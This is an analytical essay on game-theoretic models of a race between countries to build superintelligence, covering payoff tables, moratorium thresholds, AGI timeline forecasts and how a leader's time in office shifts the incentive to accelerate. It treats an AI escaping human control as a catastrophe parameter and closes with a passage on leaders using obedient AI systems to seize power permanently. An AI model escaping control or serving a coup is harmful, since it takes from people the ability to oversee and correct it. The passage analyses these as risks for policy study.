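In the RAND game, accelerating is always the best reply to a rival that accelerates, however large c is. Both payoffs in the right-hand column of the table contain −c, so the risk cancels out and only the racing gain of 0.20 is left. This follows from the assumption that one accelerating country creates the whole risk and a second adds nothing. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that the game would change if two racers were more dangerous than one.

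Suppose that the first country to accelerate adds 0.10 to the risk cost, as before, and the second adds another 0.25, perhaps because each government cuts more corners when it thinks the other is close behind. Accelerating is still better than holding back against a cautious rival. Against an accelerating rival, it yields 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15, less than the 0.20 from holding back. Each country would then prefer to be the only one accelerating. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Abraham and colleagues think chicken is unrealistic for AGI, but they consider it only with c fixed, in which case chicken would require the cautious country to be more likely to win.

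A second racer might also add some risk but less than the first, as happens if only the winner's carelessness matters. A lone accelerator wins 70% of the time in the running example, so it creates 70% of the risk that exists when both accelerate, and the second racer adds the other 30%. Let R be the total payoff lost to risk when both accelerate. Accelerating then beats restraint against a cautious rival if 0.70R is below 0.20, and against an accelerating one if 0.30R is below 0.20. The game is a prisoner's dilemma up to R = 0.29 and a stag hunt from there to 0.67. Above 0.67, a country does better to hold back even if its rival races, which never happens in the original game.

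Uncertainty about arrival has a similar effect once the game includes P and k from the basic formula. Against a cautious rival, racing in the running example still breaks even at P = 20%. If the rival is already accelerating and a second racer adds no risk, the net incentive to race is P × 0.20 − 0.02, which breaks even at P = 10%. Two countries that put P above 20% are in a prisoner's dilemma. Between 10% and 20% they are in a stag hunt, where a government can have good reason to join a race that it would not have started. Below 10%, both should hold back whatever the other does.

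All this assumes that neither country can react to the other. If the rival copies the acceleration, the country's chance of coming first falls back to 50%, but the added risk and cost remain. At P = 50%, the net incentive falls from +0.03 to −0.07. If the rival would otherwise stay at the baseline, accelerating is worthwhile only when the chance of it copying is below 30%. Governments often learn of each other's large AI projects within months, so this threshold may matter more than the dominance argument, which applies only when each side must choose without seeing the other's choice.

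### Racing against not building at all

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post from August 2026 by a philosophy teacher, compares building superintelligence with not building it. The post responds to Aschenbrenner and to Hunter Ash, who argues that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent in AI because a country without superintelligence can't retaliate against one that has it. Ash concludes that a country should keep racing unless it puts the chance of doom "well north of 50%".

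The post's model has four inputs:

- W is what a country gains by winning, compared with a world in which nobody builds superintelligence.
- Losing to a rival that keeps control of its AI costs the same amount, W.
- D is the size of the loss if the winner's AI escapes control, which both countries suffer.
- q is the chance of that loss of control.

If both sides build, each has an even chance of finishing first, so the expected gains and losses from the contest cancel out, leaving only the danger.

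| Own choice | Rival doesn't build | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Don't build | 0 | −(1 − q)W − qD |
| Build | (1 − q)W − qD | −qD |

Against a rival that doesn't build, building is worthwhile if (1 − q)W is greater than qD. Solving for q gives the critical chance of doom:

q* = W / (W + D)

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below q* and a stag hunt above it, because above q* building is still the best reply to a rival that builds but no longer to one that doesn't. If doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, q* is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, q* is 1%. Ash's 50% is correct only if doom is as bad as winning is good, which few people who take extinction seriously would accept.

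q* doesn't depend on how bad losing is. When nobody else is building, a country can't lose the race, so the fear of losing gives it no reason to start. But the worse losing is, the surer a country must be that its rival will refrain before it should refrain too. Suppose doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good and has a 20% chance, well above q*. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a country should refrain when it is at least 44% sure that its rival will. If losing is five times as bad, it needs to be 71% sure. Ash's worry about coming second is therefore a good argument for verification, but it doesn't show that an agreement would fail if each side could verify the other's compliance.

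The running example's unit is the gap between first and second place, whereas W, the gain from winning used to calculate q*, is the gap between first place and a world without superintelligence. If that world lies halfway between winning and losing, as the post assumes, W is only 0.5 on the running example's scale. A catastrophe of severity 2 is then 4 times as bad as winning is good, which gives q* = 20%. This is the total risk at which a country should refuse to build superintelligence. In the RAND game with the same severity, accelerating stops being worthwhile once it adds 10 percentage points to the risk. A government that expects superintelligence to arrive anyway needs this second threshold, because it is deciding only whether to hurry.

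One reader of the post objected that the gain from winning could match or exceed the loss from doom, because the winner could use the resources of the whole reachable universe according to its own values. He then set this aside because real decision-makers don't calculate like utilitarians. His next objection is stronger. A leader might expect superintelligence to cure ageing, so that building it quickly would mean living more or less indefinitely instead of dying. The post's writer doubted that government decision-makers consider life extension, though he thought the heads of AI companies might. The reader answered that leaders will notice the possibilities of doom and life extension at about the same time, since both follow from taking superintelligence seriously. If he is right, the news that raises a leader's estimate of q could also raise W, and therefore q*.

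The same reader argued, and the post's writer agreed, that a victorious rival probably wouldn't destroy the loser and might share many of its values. A milder defeat leaves q* unchanged, but if losing is less bad than winning is good and q is very low, both countries prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint. In this situation, which game theorists call deadlock, neither country wants an agreement to hold back.

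Another commenter proposed a game in which any attempt to build superintelligence kills everyone, so holding back is never the worse choice. In the post's model this happens only when q is 100%, because only the winner's AI can cause doom. The writer conceded that if a loser's AI could also cause it, holding back might become dominant over a range of high values of q. Suppose each country's AI independently has the same chance q of causing doom. Building when a rival builds is then worthwhile only if q is below W/D, which is 11% if doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good. The stag hunt, which covered everything above 10%, now covers only values between 10% and 11%. Above 11%, a country should hold back even if its rival builds. The real danger from a loser's AI is probably somewhere between zero and the level assumed here, since an AI that is already dominant might prevent the catastrophe.

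The post also notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who head Anthropic and xAI, have each put the chance of AI takeover at 10% or more, and that President Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control. This is weak evidence that governments are above q*. The two probabilities come from company heads, and a 10% chance exceeds q* only for someone who considers doom more than 9 times as bad as winning is good. Nobody has published such a ratio for Washington or Beijing.

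### Pausing and still having a winner

Much of this literature builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that team's safety level. With two teams, μ = 1, and each team considering a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, the risk of disaster is 50% if neither team knows either team's capability, including its own. The risk rises to 67% if both teams know both capabilities, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. If the teams consider a rival's victory only half as bad as a disaster, the two risks fall to 0% and 42%.

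Roussel and colleagues replace this sliding scale of safety with two options, racing or a complete moratorium, and ask when a state would choose the moratorium. W here is their winner's advantage, so a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, while a catastrophe is worth −C to both states. Δ is the leader's lead in capability, and σ is the technological uncertainty. If both states race or both pause, the leader's chance of winning follows a logistic contest function:

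F = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

With no lead, F is 50%. As the lead grows relative to σ, F approaches 100%.

A state that pauses is certain to keep control of its AI if it wins. A state that races keeps control with probability z, which Roussel and colleagues write as s and set at 0.85. Racing while the other state pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^b, where b = (1 − z)/σ. With σ = 0.1, b is 1.5 and the odds rise about 4.5 times. If two evenly matched states start with a 50% chance each, racing while the other pauses raises a state's chance to 82%, a gain of 32 points compared with 20 in the running example.

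To find the first break-even point, take two such states with W = 1. Racing against a pause raises the chance of winning by 32 points, each worth W. But 15% of the racer's wins now end in catastrophe, and each of these turns a payoff of 1 into −C. Racing and pausing are equally good when

0.32 × 1 = 0.82 × 0.15 × (1 + C)

which gives C of about 1.6. If a catastrophe is worse than this, pausing is the best reply to a pause.

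Pausing while the rival races is much harder to justify. The state's chance of winning falls from 50% to 18%, and pausing prevents a catastrophe only if that state wins. The total risk of catastrophe therefore falls only from 15%, when both race, to 12.3%. The state gives up most of its chance of winning to reduce the risk by 2.7 percentage points, which is worthwhile only if C is above about 8.9.

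The general conditions, with ℓ as a state's own chance of losing when both make the same choice, are:

- Pausing is the best reply to a pause if C > Wℓ(1 − e^(−b)) / (1 − z) − 1.
- Pausing is the best reply to a race if C > zWℓ(e^b − 1) / (1 − z) − 1.

Applying each condition to both the leader and the laggard gives the paper's four thresholds, which reduce to two when the states are evenly matched. When C is below 1.6, racing is dominant, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9 the game is a stag hunt, which they call Trust, and above 8.9 pausing is dominant, which they call Safe Harmony. If the loser receives enough of the benefits to bring W down to 0.7, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

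The world of Trust covers very different situations. A state should pause only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival will do the same when C = 2, but it needs to be only 20% sure when C = 5. The paper's charts show both cases in the same coloured region, even though a treaty with weak inspections might be enough at C = 5 and almost useless at C = 2.

### What a lead changes

The table gives the thresholds for three illustrative lead sizes, calculated from the formulas above with W = 1, z = 0.85 and σ = 0.1.

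| Value of C above which a state pauses | Even match (F = 50%) | Small lead (F = 73%) | Larger lead (F = 88%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, if the laggard pauses | 1.6 | 0.4 | any |
| Leader, if the laggard races | 8.9 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| Laggard, if the leader pauses | 1.6 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Laggard, if the leader races | 8.9 | 13.4 | 16.4 |

A lead makes the leader more cautious, because the leader has less to gain from racing, and makes the laggard more reckless. When C = 2, evenly matched states can sustain a mutual pause if they trust each other. With a small lead, the laggard races whatever the leader does, and the leader races in response. With the larger lead, the laggard still races but the leader pauses, because it has a 62% chance of winning even if it pauses. Roussel and colleagues call this last case Subversion.

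The paper describes Preemption as most common when two states are near parity. With these inputs, however, the range of C in which both states are certain to race is widest at a moderate lead, when F is about 79%. The range then extends up to C = 3.1, compared with 1.6 at exact parity. A government that gains or loses a little ground could therefore make a race harder to avoid. This result depends on both sides knowing the size of the lead, which the model assumes.

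The leader's caution also depends on the model's assumption that if both states pause, someone still wins and the leader's chance of winning stays the same. A real moratorium could erode its lead, since a rival may learn from published research or acquire more chips while frontier development stops. A leader that expected this would be less willing to pause than the table suggests.

### Whether superintelligence arrives at all

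Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. Doubling it to 0.2 lowers the thresholds for evenly matched states from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2, which they explain by saying that neither side is sure it can win even if it races. But in their contest function the two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so the model leaves out the possibility that superintelligence never arrives. A larger σ instead makes the winner depend more on chance. Racing while the other state pauses then raises a state's chance of winning to only 68%, instead of 82%, which makes racing less tempting.

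To account for doubt about whether superintelligence will arrive, a government can multiply the gain from racing by P, the probability that it arrives, and subtract k, the ordinary cost of racing, as in the basic formula. With C = 1 and evenly matched states, racing against a pause is worth 0.072 if superintelligence arrives. If the ordinary cost is 0.02, racing is worthwhile only if P is above about 28%. Without an ordinary cost, P would scale every payoff equally and the thresholds would not change.

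The safety level z also determines both how dangerous racing is and how much speed it adds, so a safer race is automatically a slower one. If racing carried a 5% risk instead of 15%, the threshold for replying to a pause with a pause would rise from 1.6 to 2.9, as one would expect. But the threshold for pausing while the rival races would fall from 8.9 to 5.2, because racing would give the rival a smaller advantage. The model doesn't cover a state that could go faster at no extra risk, for instance by buying more chips.

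The 15% rests on surveys of expert opinion. In one survey of over 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes such as a permanent loss of human control. Roussel and colleagues warn that such estimates are very uncertain. The model also assigns all of this risk to racing and none to pausing. Researchers who fear advanced AI may expect some of the danger to remain however slowly the technology arrives, and if so, the model overstates the benefit of a moratorium.

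They also argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, which would bring a moratorium closer to being in each state's interest. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several governments set up after the Bletchley Park summit of 2023. A Reuters/Ipsos poll, for example, found that 61% of Americans believed AI poses risks to humanity. Most of this evidence concerns how worried people are or how likely they think a disaster is. But C is how bad a disaster would be compared with a safe win, and no pollster asks whether it would be more than 1.6 or 8.9 times as bad. The evidence suggests that governments noticed the danger, but it doesn't show whether they are above or below either threshold.

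### When waiting stops being safer

Option value is the benefit of keeping an irreversible choice open while learning more. A company that might ruin itself by releasing an untested product has good reason to wait. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a race for AGI can remove this reason. In his model, the first country to deploy AGI pays an investment cost I and gains V if the system is safe, which has probability π. If it isn't safe, both countries lose D. When the winner takes everything, a country prefers deploying to letting its rival deploy once V exceeds I/π. D cancels out because an unsafe system does the country the same harm whoever deploys it. But deployment has a positive expected value only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

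Suppose I = 4, π = 80% and D = 100. Once the prize is worth 5, a country will deploy before its rival can, even though it expects a net loss from deploying unless the prize is worth more than 30. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If D doubles to 200, the lower limit stays at 5 and the upper limit rises to 55, so a worse catastrophe enlarges the region without deterring either country. The problem is worse if each country thinks it is the more careful one. A country that puts its own chance of safe deployment at 80% and its rival's at 70% would rather deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing.

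Tan's result, like the right-hand column of the RAND game, comes from comparing going first with a rival going first at the same moment and with the same risk. He defends this by saying that Abraham and colleagues model the choice before a race begins, whereas he models a race already under way. But in his own model safety improves with research time, and he leaves the value of waiting to later work. Suppose the rival would need another year to deploy, and that the extra research would raise π from 80% to 90%. Even if waiting meant certain defeat, the country would now deploy at once only if the prize were worth more than 17.5, instead of 5. With D = 200 this threshold rises to 30, so a larger potential catastrophe is again a reason to hold back.

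A government in this position needs to know how far behind its rival is. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm the early part of a race by showing each country that the other can't deploy yet. Near the end, monitoring could have the opposite effect, because a trailing country that sees its rival about to finish may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

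## Whether superintelligence arrives before the government leaves office

Most of the models so far assume that whoever decides to race will still be in office when the race ends, but a real leader may leave before superintelligence arrives. A forecast of when it will arrive therefore helps a leader judge whether superintelligence is likely enough to justify the ordinary downsides of accelerating, and whether the present government or a later one would benefit from winning.

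### What the chance of arrival can change

In the basic formula, P(g − c) − k, P multiplies both the gain from racing, g, and the loss from added risk, c, so it can't change the sign of g − c. If g is larger than c, P determines only whether P(g − c) exceeds k.

The repeated version of the RAND game, in which AGI may arrive in any round and the countries earn interim returns until it does, shows this in more detail. Let h be the chance of arrival in each round, which Abraham and colleagues write as 1 − p. If both countries keep the same pace throughout, each one's long-run payoff is

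payoff on arrival + ((1 − h) / h) × interim return per round

The fraction (1 − h)/h is the average number of rounds that pass without AGI, which is nine if h is 10% and one if h is 50%. AGI always arrives eventually in this model, so h affects only how long the countries wait. Written with h, the earlier condition for holding back against a cautious rival is

(h / (1 − h)) × (g − c) < interim benefit of holding back, per round

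In the running example, g − c is 0.10. If holding back earns an extra 0.02 per round (k), accelerating and holding back are worth the same when h is about 17%. The average wait is then five rounds, so accelerating gives up 0.10 over the wait and gains 0.10 on arrival. The basic formula gave 20% because it counts k even in the round when superintelligence arrives.

If accelerating leaves returns along the way unchanged, h has no effect on the choice. If accelerating raises them, a lower h favours accelerating. Suppose c is 0.30, so that g − c is −0.10, and the faster pace brings in an extra 0.02 per round. A country then does better to accelerate when h is below 17%, because it expects to collect the extra returns for more than five rounds before it faces the risk.

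### Retaliation and a leader's last round

Each country can also base its pace on what the other has done. Under a strategy called grim trigger, both stay at the baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. The country that accelerates first gets a head start for only one round.

Suppose a country earns 0.02 in each round of mutual restraint and nothing in any round in which it accelerates. Under Abraham and colleagues' formula, mutual restraint is then stable as long as h is below about 57%, compared with 17% when the rival never responds. At h = 30%, for example, the head start has an expected value of 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.06, while the added risk, which remains until AGI arrives, reduces expected value by 0.10.

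A round in this calculation is the time a rival needs to notice the acceleration and respond, and h is the chance that AGI arrives within a round. If AGI has a 40% chance of arriving in a year and the rival takes three months to respond, h is about 12%. If the rival takes the whole year, h is 40%. Better detection shortens the round and lowers h, which makes restraint easier to sustain even if nobody's forecast changes.

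The threat of retaliation is weaker if everyone knows when the game will end. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, neither country can punish the other after the last round, so both accelerate in that round. Since they will accelerate then anyway, they have nothing to lose by accelerating in the round before, and so on back to the start. Countries in an AI race have no known final date, but a president with a fixed term does. If retaliation would take a year and the president leaves in six months, the successor will bear most of it. A president who cares little about the successor's problems is therefore harder to deter.

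### A win under a successor

Leaving office also reduces what the president can gain. The in-office share, q, is the chance that superintelligence, if it arrives in the period the government considers, arrives before the handover of office. The after-office weight, s, is how much the government values a win under its successor, as a fraction of a win in its own time. On average, a win is then worth

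w = q + (1 − q)s

of its full value, and the net incentive becomes P(gw − c) − k.

Suppose s is 0.2, so a win under the successor counts for a fifth as much as a win in office. If the racing gain is 0.20 and the loss from added risk is 0.10, accelerating is worthwhile only if w exceeds 0.5, which requires q to be above 37.5%, even with no ordinary cost. With an ordinary cost of 0.02 and P = 50%, w must exceed 0.7, which requires q to be above 62.5%. Changing the in-office share can therefore reverse the sign of the bracket, while changing P cannot.

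One way to estimate s is to consider who might succeed the president. If a president values a party colleague's win half as much as their own, places no value on an opponent's win, and gives the party a 40% chance of keeping the White House, then s is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A reader's comment on *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, a 2026 LessWrong post by Seth Herd, cites prediction-market odds of 22% for Vice President JD Vance and 13% for Secretary of State Marco Rubio, with every other Republican below 5%. These odds imply that the party's chance is at least 35%, but they don't measure how much President Trump would value Vance winning the AI race.

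The weight s also depends on what the leader wants from a win. A leader who has left office loses most of the personal credit but still benefits from protection against a hostile rival, because a former president still lives in the country. If 70% of the prize is national security and the leader values that equally under any successor, s is at least 0.7. Accelerating is then worthwhile at any value of q in the example. A leader who fears defeat should therefore be less sensitive to the electoral calendar than one who wants personal credit.

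### Whether a later catastrophe counts in full

The calculation discounts a later win but counts a catastrophe in full whenever it comes. This assumption makes leaders more cautious, and it isn't obviously right. The table shows the break-even q for three ways of weighing a catastrophe that happens after the handover, with s = 0.2.

| Weight of a later catastrophe | Break-even q, no ordinary cost | Break-even q, k = 0.02 and P = 50% |
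|---|---|---|
| 1 (counts in full) | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| 0.6 | 17% | 50% |
| 0.2 (same as a later win) | none, always worthwhile | 25% |

If the leader discounts the catastrophe as heavily as the win, the bracket becomes w(g − c) and its sign no longer depends on q. A short time horizon then shrinks the gain, as a low P does, but doesn't turn it into a loss.

Which row applies depends on the kind of catastrophe. Another reader of Herd's post argues that a president who thinks AI threatens his family's survival will act vigorously against it, even if voters have no strong feelings. Extinction would kill a president even after he left office, so it should count almost in full. A cyberattack or a financial crash in 2031 would mainly damage the successor's reputation. Abraham and colleagues include misuse, loss of control and instability between great powers in the same cost, c, so a leader would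 probably discount only part of it.

### Bringing the date forward

We have assumed so far that accelerating raises the chance of winning without changing when superintelligence arrives. In practice, accelerating should also make it arrive sooner, which gives a leader who is about to leave office a further reason to hurry.

Suppose q is 25% at the ordinary pace and 40% if the country accelerates. With s = 0.2, w rises from 0.40 to 0.52. The country's chance of winning rises from 50% to 70%, as before. The gain before risk is then

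0.7 × 0.52 − 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.164

With a fixed date, the gain would be 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08 instead of 0.164. The extra chance of winning contributes 0.104 of the 0.164, and the other 0.06 comes from moving wins the country would have had anyway into the present term. Subtracting 0.10 for the added risk leaves a net incentive of +0.064, compared with −0.02 when the date is fixed, so the change of date reverses the sign. At P = 50% and k = 0.02, the net incentive is +0.012, compared with −0.03 when the date is fixed.

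The 0.06 figure depends on which outcome is valued at 0. The running example gives second place that value, which doesn't affect the result when a choice changes only who wins. It matters when a choice also changes the date, because a leader may consider losing while in office worse than having no superintelligence yet. If a world without superintelligence is halfway between winning and losing, a win is worth +0.5 and a loss −0.5. An even contest is then worth 0 whenever it happens, and the gain before subtracting risk falls to 0.104. This is barely more than the amount subtracted for risk and isn't enough to cover k as well. Bringing the date forward is therefore most attractive to a leader who expects to win, or who thinks even losing is better than waiting.

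A leader who expects to lose has a reason to delay. On the same scale, a 30% chance of winning makes the contest worth −0.2w, so a later date leaves more of the expected loss to the successor. Even a likely winner may want to avoid the technology's other effects. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects mass unemployment between 2028 and 2030, according to *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü. A party that faces voters in November 2028 might reasonably prefer that the unemployment come later.

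Kokotajlo and his colleagues also propose using global regulation to delay superintelligence until 2040. For a president who leaves in January 2029, this would reduce q to almost zero and w to 0.2. The president would have almost no chance of winning while in office, and the racing gain would fall to 0.04, well below the risk cost. Cheating would become attractive only if it could bring superintelligence forward into the president's term.

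### From a forecast to an in-office share

Forecasters usually publish a median, the date by which they think arrival is as likely as not. To turn a median into a chance of arrival before a handover, one needs an assumption about how the probability is spread over time. The simplest is a constant rate, under which the chance that superintelligence has not yet arrived halves every M years, where M is the time until the median. With T years left in office,

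chance of arrival before the handover = 1 − 2^(−T/M)

The current US presidential term ends on 20 January 2029, so in mid-December 2026 it has 2.1 years left. The table shows the formula's results for four medians. It also shows P, q and the net incentive for a government period of ten years, using the example's values of g, c and k and a fixed arrival date.

| Median | Chance before the handover | P (ten years) | q | Net incentive, s = 0.2 | Net incentive, s = 1 |
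|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2028 | 61% | 99% | 62% | +0.018 | +0.079 |
| Mid-2030 | 34% | 86% | 39% | −0.018 | +0.066 |
| October 2032 | 22% | 70% | 32% | −0.026 | +0.050 |
| 2050 | 6% | 26% | 24% | −0.026 | +0.006 |

Accelerating is worthwhile under all four forecasts if the president values a successor's win as much as their own, but only under the earliest one if they value it a fifth as much.

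The second column is P multiplied by q, so it is smaller than q. With the 2050 median, superintelligence has a 6% chance of arriving during the term, but if it arrives within ten years, the chance that it arrives in the first 2.1 years is 24%, which is q. Using 6% as q and then multiplying by P would count the doubt about arrival twice. P and q have to refer to the same period, because a longer period raises P and lowers q.

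### What the forecasts are about

None of these four medians is for superintelligence. The first two, from Kokotajlo (2026), are for an automated coder, meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's own median was mid-2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. The October 2032 median is a July 2026 forecast by users of the forecasting site Metaculus for the first general AI system. The 2050 median comes from a panel of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed for its June 2026 report on AI timelines. It is for AGI on a demanding definition, and assumes that AGI arrives before 2100.

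Superintelligence should come after all of these milestones. If it comes one year after them, the chances in the table fall from 61%, 34%, 22% and 6% to about 39%, 19%, 12% and 3%. If it comes two years after them, even the earliest forecast gives a chance of only about 4%. A leader who wants to use the advantage as well as announce it needs more time, for instance to build weapons or factories.

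Sözcü reports that, before the latest round of forecasts, Kokotajlo put the chance of reaching superintelligence by 2029 at about 50%. Assuming a constant rate of arrival, this implies a chance of roughly 51% before the handover if he meant the start of 2029, or 38% if he meant the end.

The rate may also not be constant, because, as Abraham and colleagues note, the chance of AGI per round could grow as knowledge accumulates. If the rate rises in proportion to time, starting from zero today, the October 2032 median implies a 9% chance before the handover instead of 22%, and the 2050 median implies less than 1%. But for the mid-2028 median, the chance increases from 61% to 72%, because a rising rate concentrates more of the probability around the median, which here falls before the handover.

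The rate could also fall. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gave a 60% chance that an automated coder would arrive by January 2030 and an 80% chance that it would arrive by January 2035. A constant rate that gives 60% by 2030 would give 90% by 2035, so his forecast implies that the rate roughly halves after 2030. This would make sense if current methods will either work soon or run into an obstacle that takes years to remove. A median alone doesn't show whether a forecaster expects the rate to fall or keep rising, so a government should ask forecasters directly for the chance of arrival before the date it cares about.

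### The forecasts of November 2026

On 5 November, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a report on the pace of AI development at Anthropic. Four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that progress, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping with the work.

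Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) replaced the AI Futures Project's earlier forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely solely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If the monthly chance of its arrival stays constant, there is a 58–88% chance it will arrive before the January 2029 handover.

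If superintelligence followed expert-level AI immediately, P would be close to 100%, which would lower the break-even q from 62.5% to about 50%. Accelerating would then be worthwhile for the president in the example even with s = 0.2. If superintelligence took another year, the range would be about 36–67%, which includes the break-even point. For a leader who cares mainly about winning while in office, the time between expert-level AI and superintelligence could therefore determine whether accelerating is worthwhile.

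There are reasons to treat the new dates with caution. Lifland and colleagues tried several methods, and most of them predict a superhuman AI researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the data comes from one company, and some of it is employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them, which may be too optimistic. The group's main model also failed to predict the current pace. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version put the chance of such a large speed-up from AI by November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues are still unsure why.

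Outsiders can't check the central evidence because Anthropic redacted the most important parts of the METR report, according to Mother Jones. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said those parts were proprietary and could help competitors. He agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A government could ask to see the redacted evidence before committing to a race, and that evidence might be more useful to it than another public forecast.

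Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, also thinks timelines should be shorter, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. He warns against plans that work only if the crucial events happen in 2027, and against plans that need more time than that.

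The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that the tasks AI can complete in real research are much shorter than the benchmarks suggest. Between June and October, the length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than the AI Futures Project's original scenario or METR's trend had predicted. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because, he argues, the company hasn't released figures of similar quality. The two sides are therefore partly describing different companies, and both could be right. If so, a government that wants to know when superintelligence will first arrive should give more weight to the evidence from the faster company.

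A government that can't decide between the camps should average their probabilities instead of their dates. If it gives 20% weight to a forecaster who sees a 75% chance of arrival before the handover, and 80% weight to one who sees a 6% chance, its own estimate should be about 20%. Averaging the two medians would give a date in the mid-2040s and a chance below 10%, which gives too little weight to the possibility that the first forecaster is right.

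The November forecasts from the AI Futures Project also assume that nobody substantially slows development on purpose. Until August, it was unclear whether the group's forecasts allowed for a slowdown. The group then decided that its dates would apply only if progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. A government choosing between racing and restraint should therefore not use these dates for both options. They are closer to what it should expect if it accelerates, and a cautious policy would have later dates and a lower q.

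### Leaders without a fixed term

Many leaders don't know when they will leave. If superintelligence arrives at a constant rate a, and the leader loses power at a constant rate e, the chance that superintelligence comes first is

q = a / (a + e)

This assumes an unlimited period, so P is 100%. The October 2032 median implies an arrival rate of about 12% a year. The probability that superintelligence arrives before the leader leaves office, q, is then about 32% for a leader with an exit rate of 25% a year, who lasts four years on average, and about 66% for a leader with an exit rate of 6%.

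Archigos, a dataset by the political scientists Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, records when and how national leaders have gained and lost power since 1875. Forecasters can use it to calculate the rate at which similar leaders leave office. The choice of group matters a lot, because an average over all countries mixes prime ministers who last a few months with autocrats who last for decades.

Since the Communist Party took power in China in October 1949, Mao Zedong, Hua Guofeng, Deng Xiaoping, Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao have each lost or given up the leading position. Five exits in about 77 years is roughly 6.5% a year. Historians disagree about when some of these periods ended, since Deng never held the highest formal office, but this doesn't affect the count.

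If Xi Jinping faces the same exit rate and the median arrival date for superintelligence is October 2032, his q over a ten-year period is about 78%. A US president with 2.1 years left has a q of 32%. With s = 0.2 and the same illustrative values for everything else, the net incentive to accelerate is +0.025 for Xi and −0.026 for the president. The two leaders could therefore agree about the technology, the prize and the danger and still make opposite choices, because one expects to stay in office longer.

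Five exits are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and Xi's own exit rate probably rises each year because he is 73. In this example, accelerating remains worthwhile for him as long as his average rate stays below about 17%. A leader who expects to stay in power longer also has more to lose from retaliation, because he will still be in office when it comes. The calculation leaves out this effect, which could make such a leader easier to deter.

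The formula also assumes that when superintelligence arrives is independent of when the government leaves office, but the two may be linked. A government that appears to be winning the race might become more popular, while one that presides over large job losses might fall sooner.

### Parties, officials and the next president

The state may race even if the present leader has little to gain from it. Officials in the armed forces, intelligence agencies and ministries often serve under several leaders, so a win in 2032 may be worth as much to them as one in 2028. They draft the leader's options and carry out the policy. If they control the decision, s is close to 1 and the last column of the table applies. Parties fall in between, since they outlast a leader but may lose power when the leader does. In China, power has always passed between leaders of the same party, which should raise s for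 anyone who cares about the party's survival.

Herd argues that much of the probability of AGI falls in the next presidential term, from 2029 to 2033, though he wrote before the November forecasts. He thinks the next president may well treat AI differently because of job losses, security problems or fear of losing control.

Suppose superintelligence hasn't arrived by January 2029 and the constant rate implied by the October 2032 median still applies. A new president would have a 38% chance of seeing it arrive within four years, compared with 22% for the current one. If the new president has a 50% chance of re-election, the chance of seeing it arrive while in office rises to about 50%, and q over ten years rises to 71%. The net incentive is then +0.018, even though no one's views about AI have changed. A rival that saw the United States show restraint in 2027 could therefore be wrong to conclude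 that it would never race.

### A leader who does not intend to leave

A handover of office also depends on the outgoing leader being unable to prevent it. Even dictators currently need soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate with them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this important obstacle if AI systems and robots that obey only the leader can replace those people. Strikes and civil disobedience would then be much less effective, and the leader could eventually discard the allies who had helped at the start. Forethought thinks this could happen even in established democracies, and that those who seized power might keep it indefinitely.

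For a leader who wants this, an in-office win is worth more than 1. If it is worth 1.5, w becomes 1.5q + (1 − q)s. At q = 25% and s = 0.2, w rises from 0.40 to 0.525, just enough for the racing gain to exceed the added risk. The gain from bringing the date forward rises proportionally more. In the earlier example, where accelerating raises q from 25% to 40%, the gain before risk grows from 0.164 to about 0.24. A leader who expects the successor to do the same might even give s a negative value, preferring that their country win before the handover or not at all.

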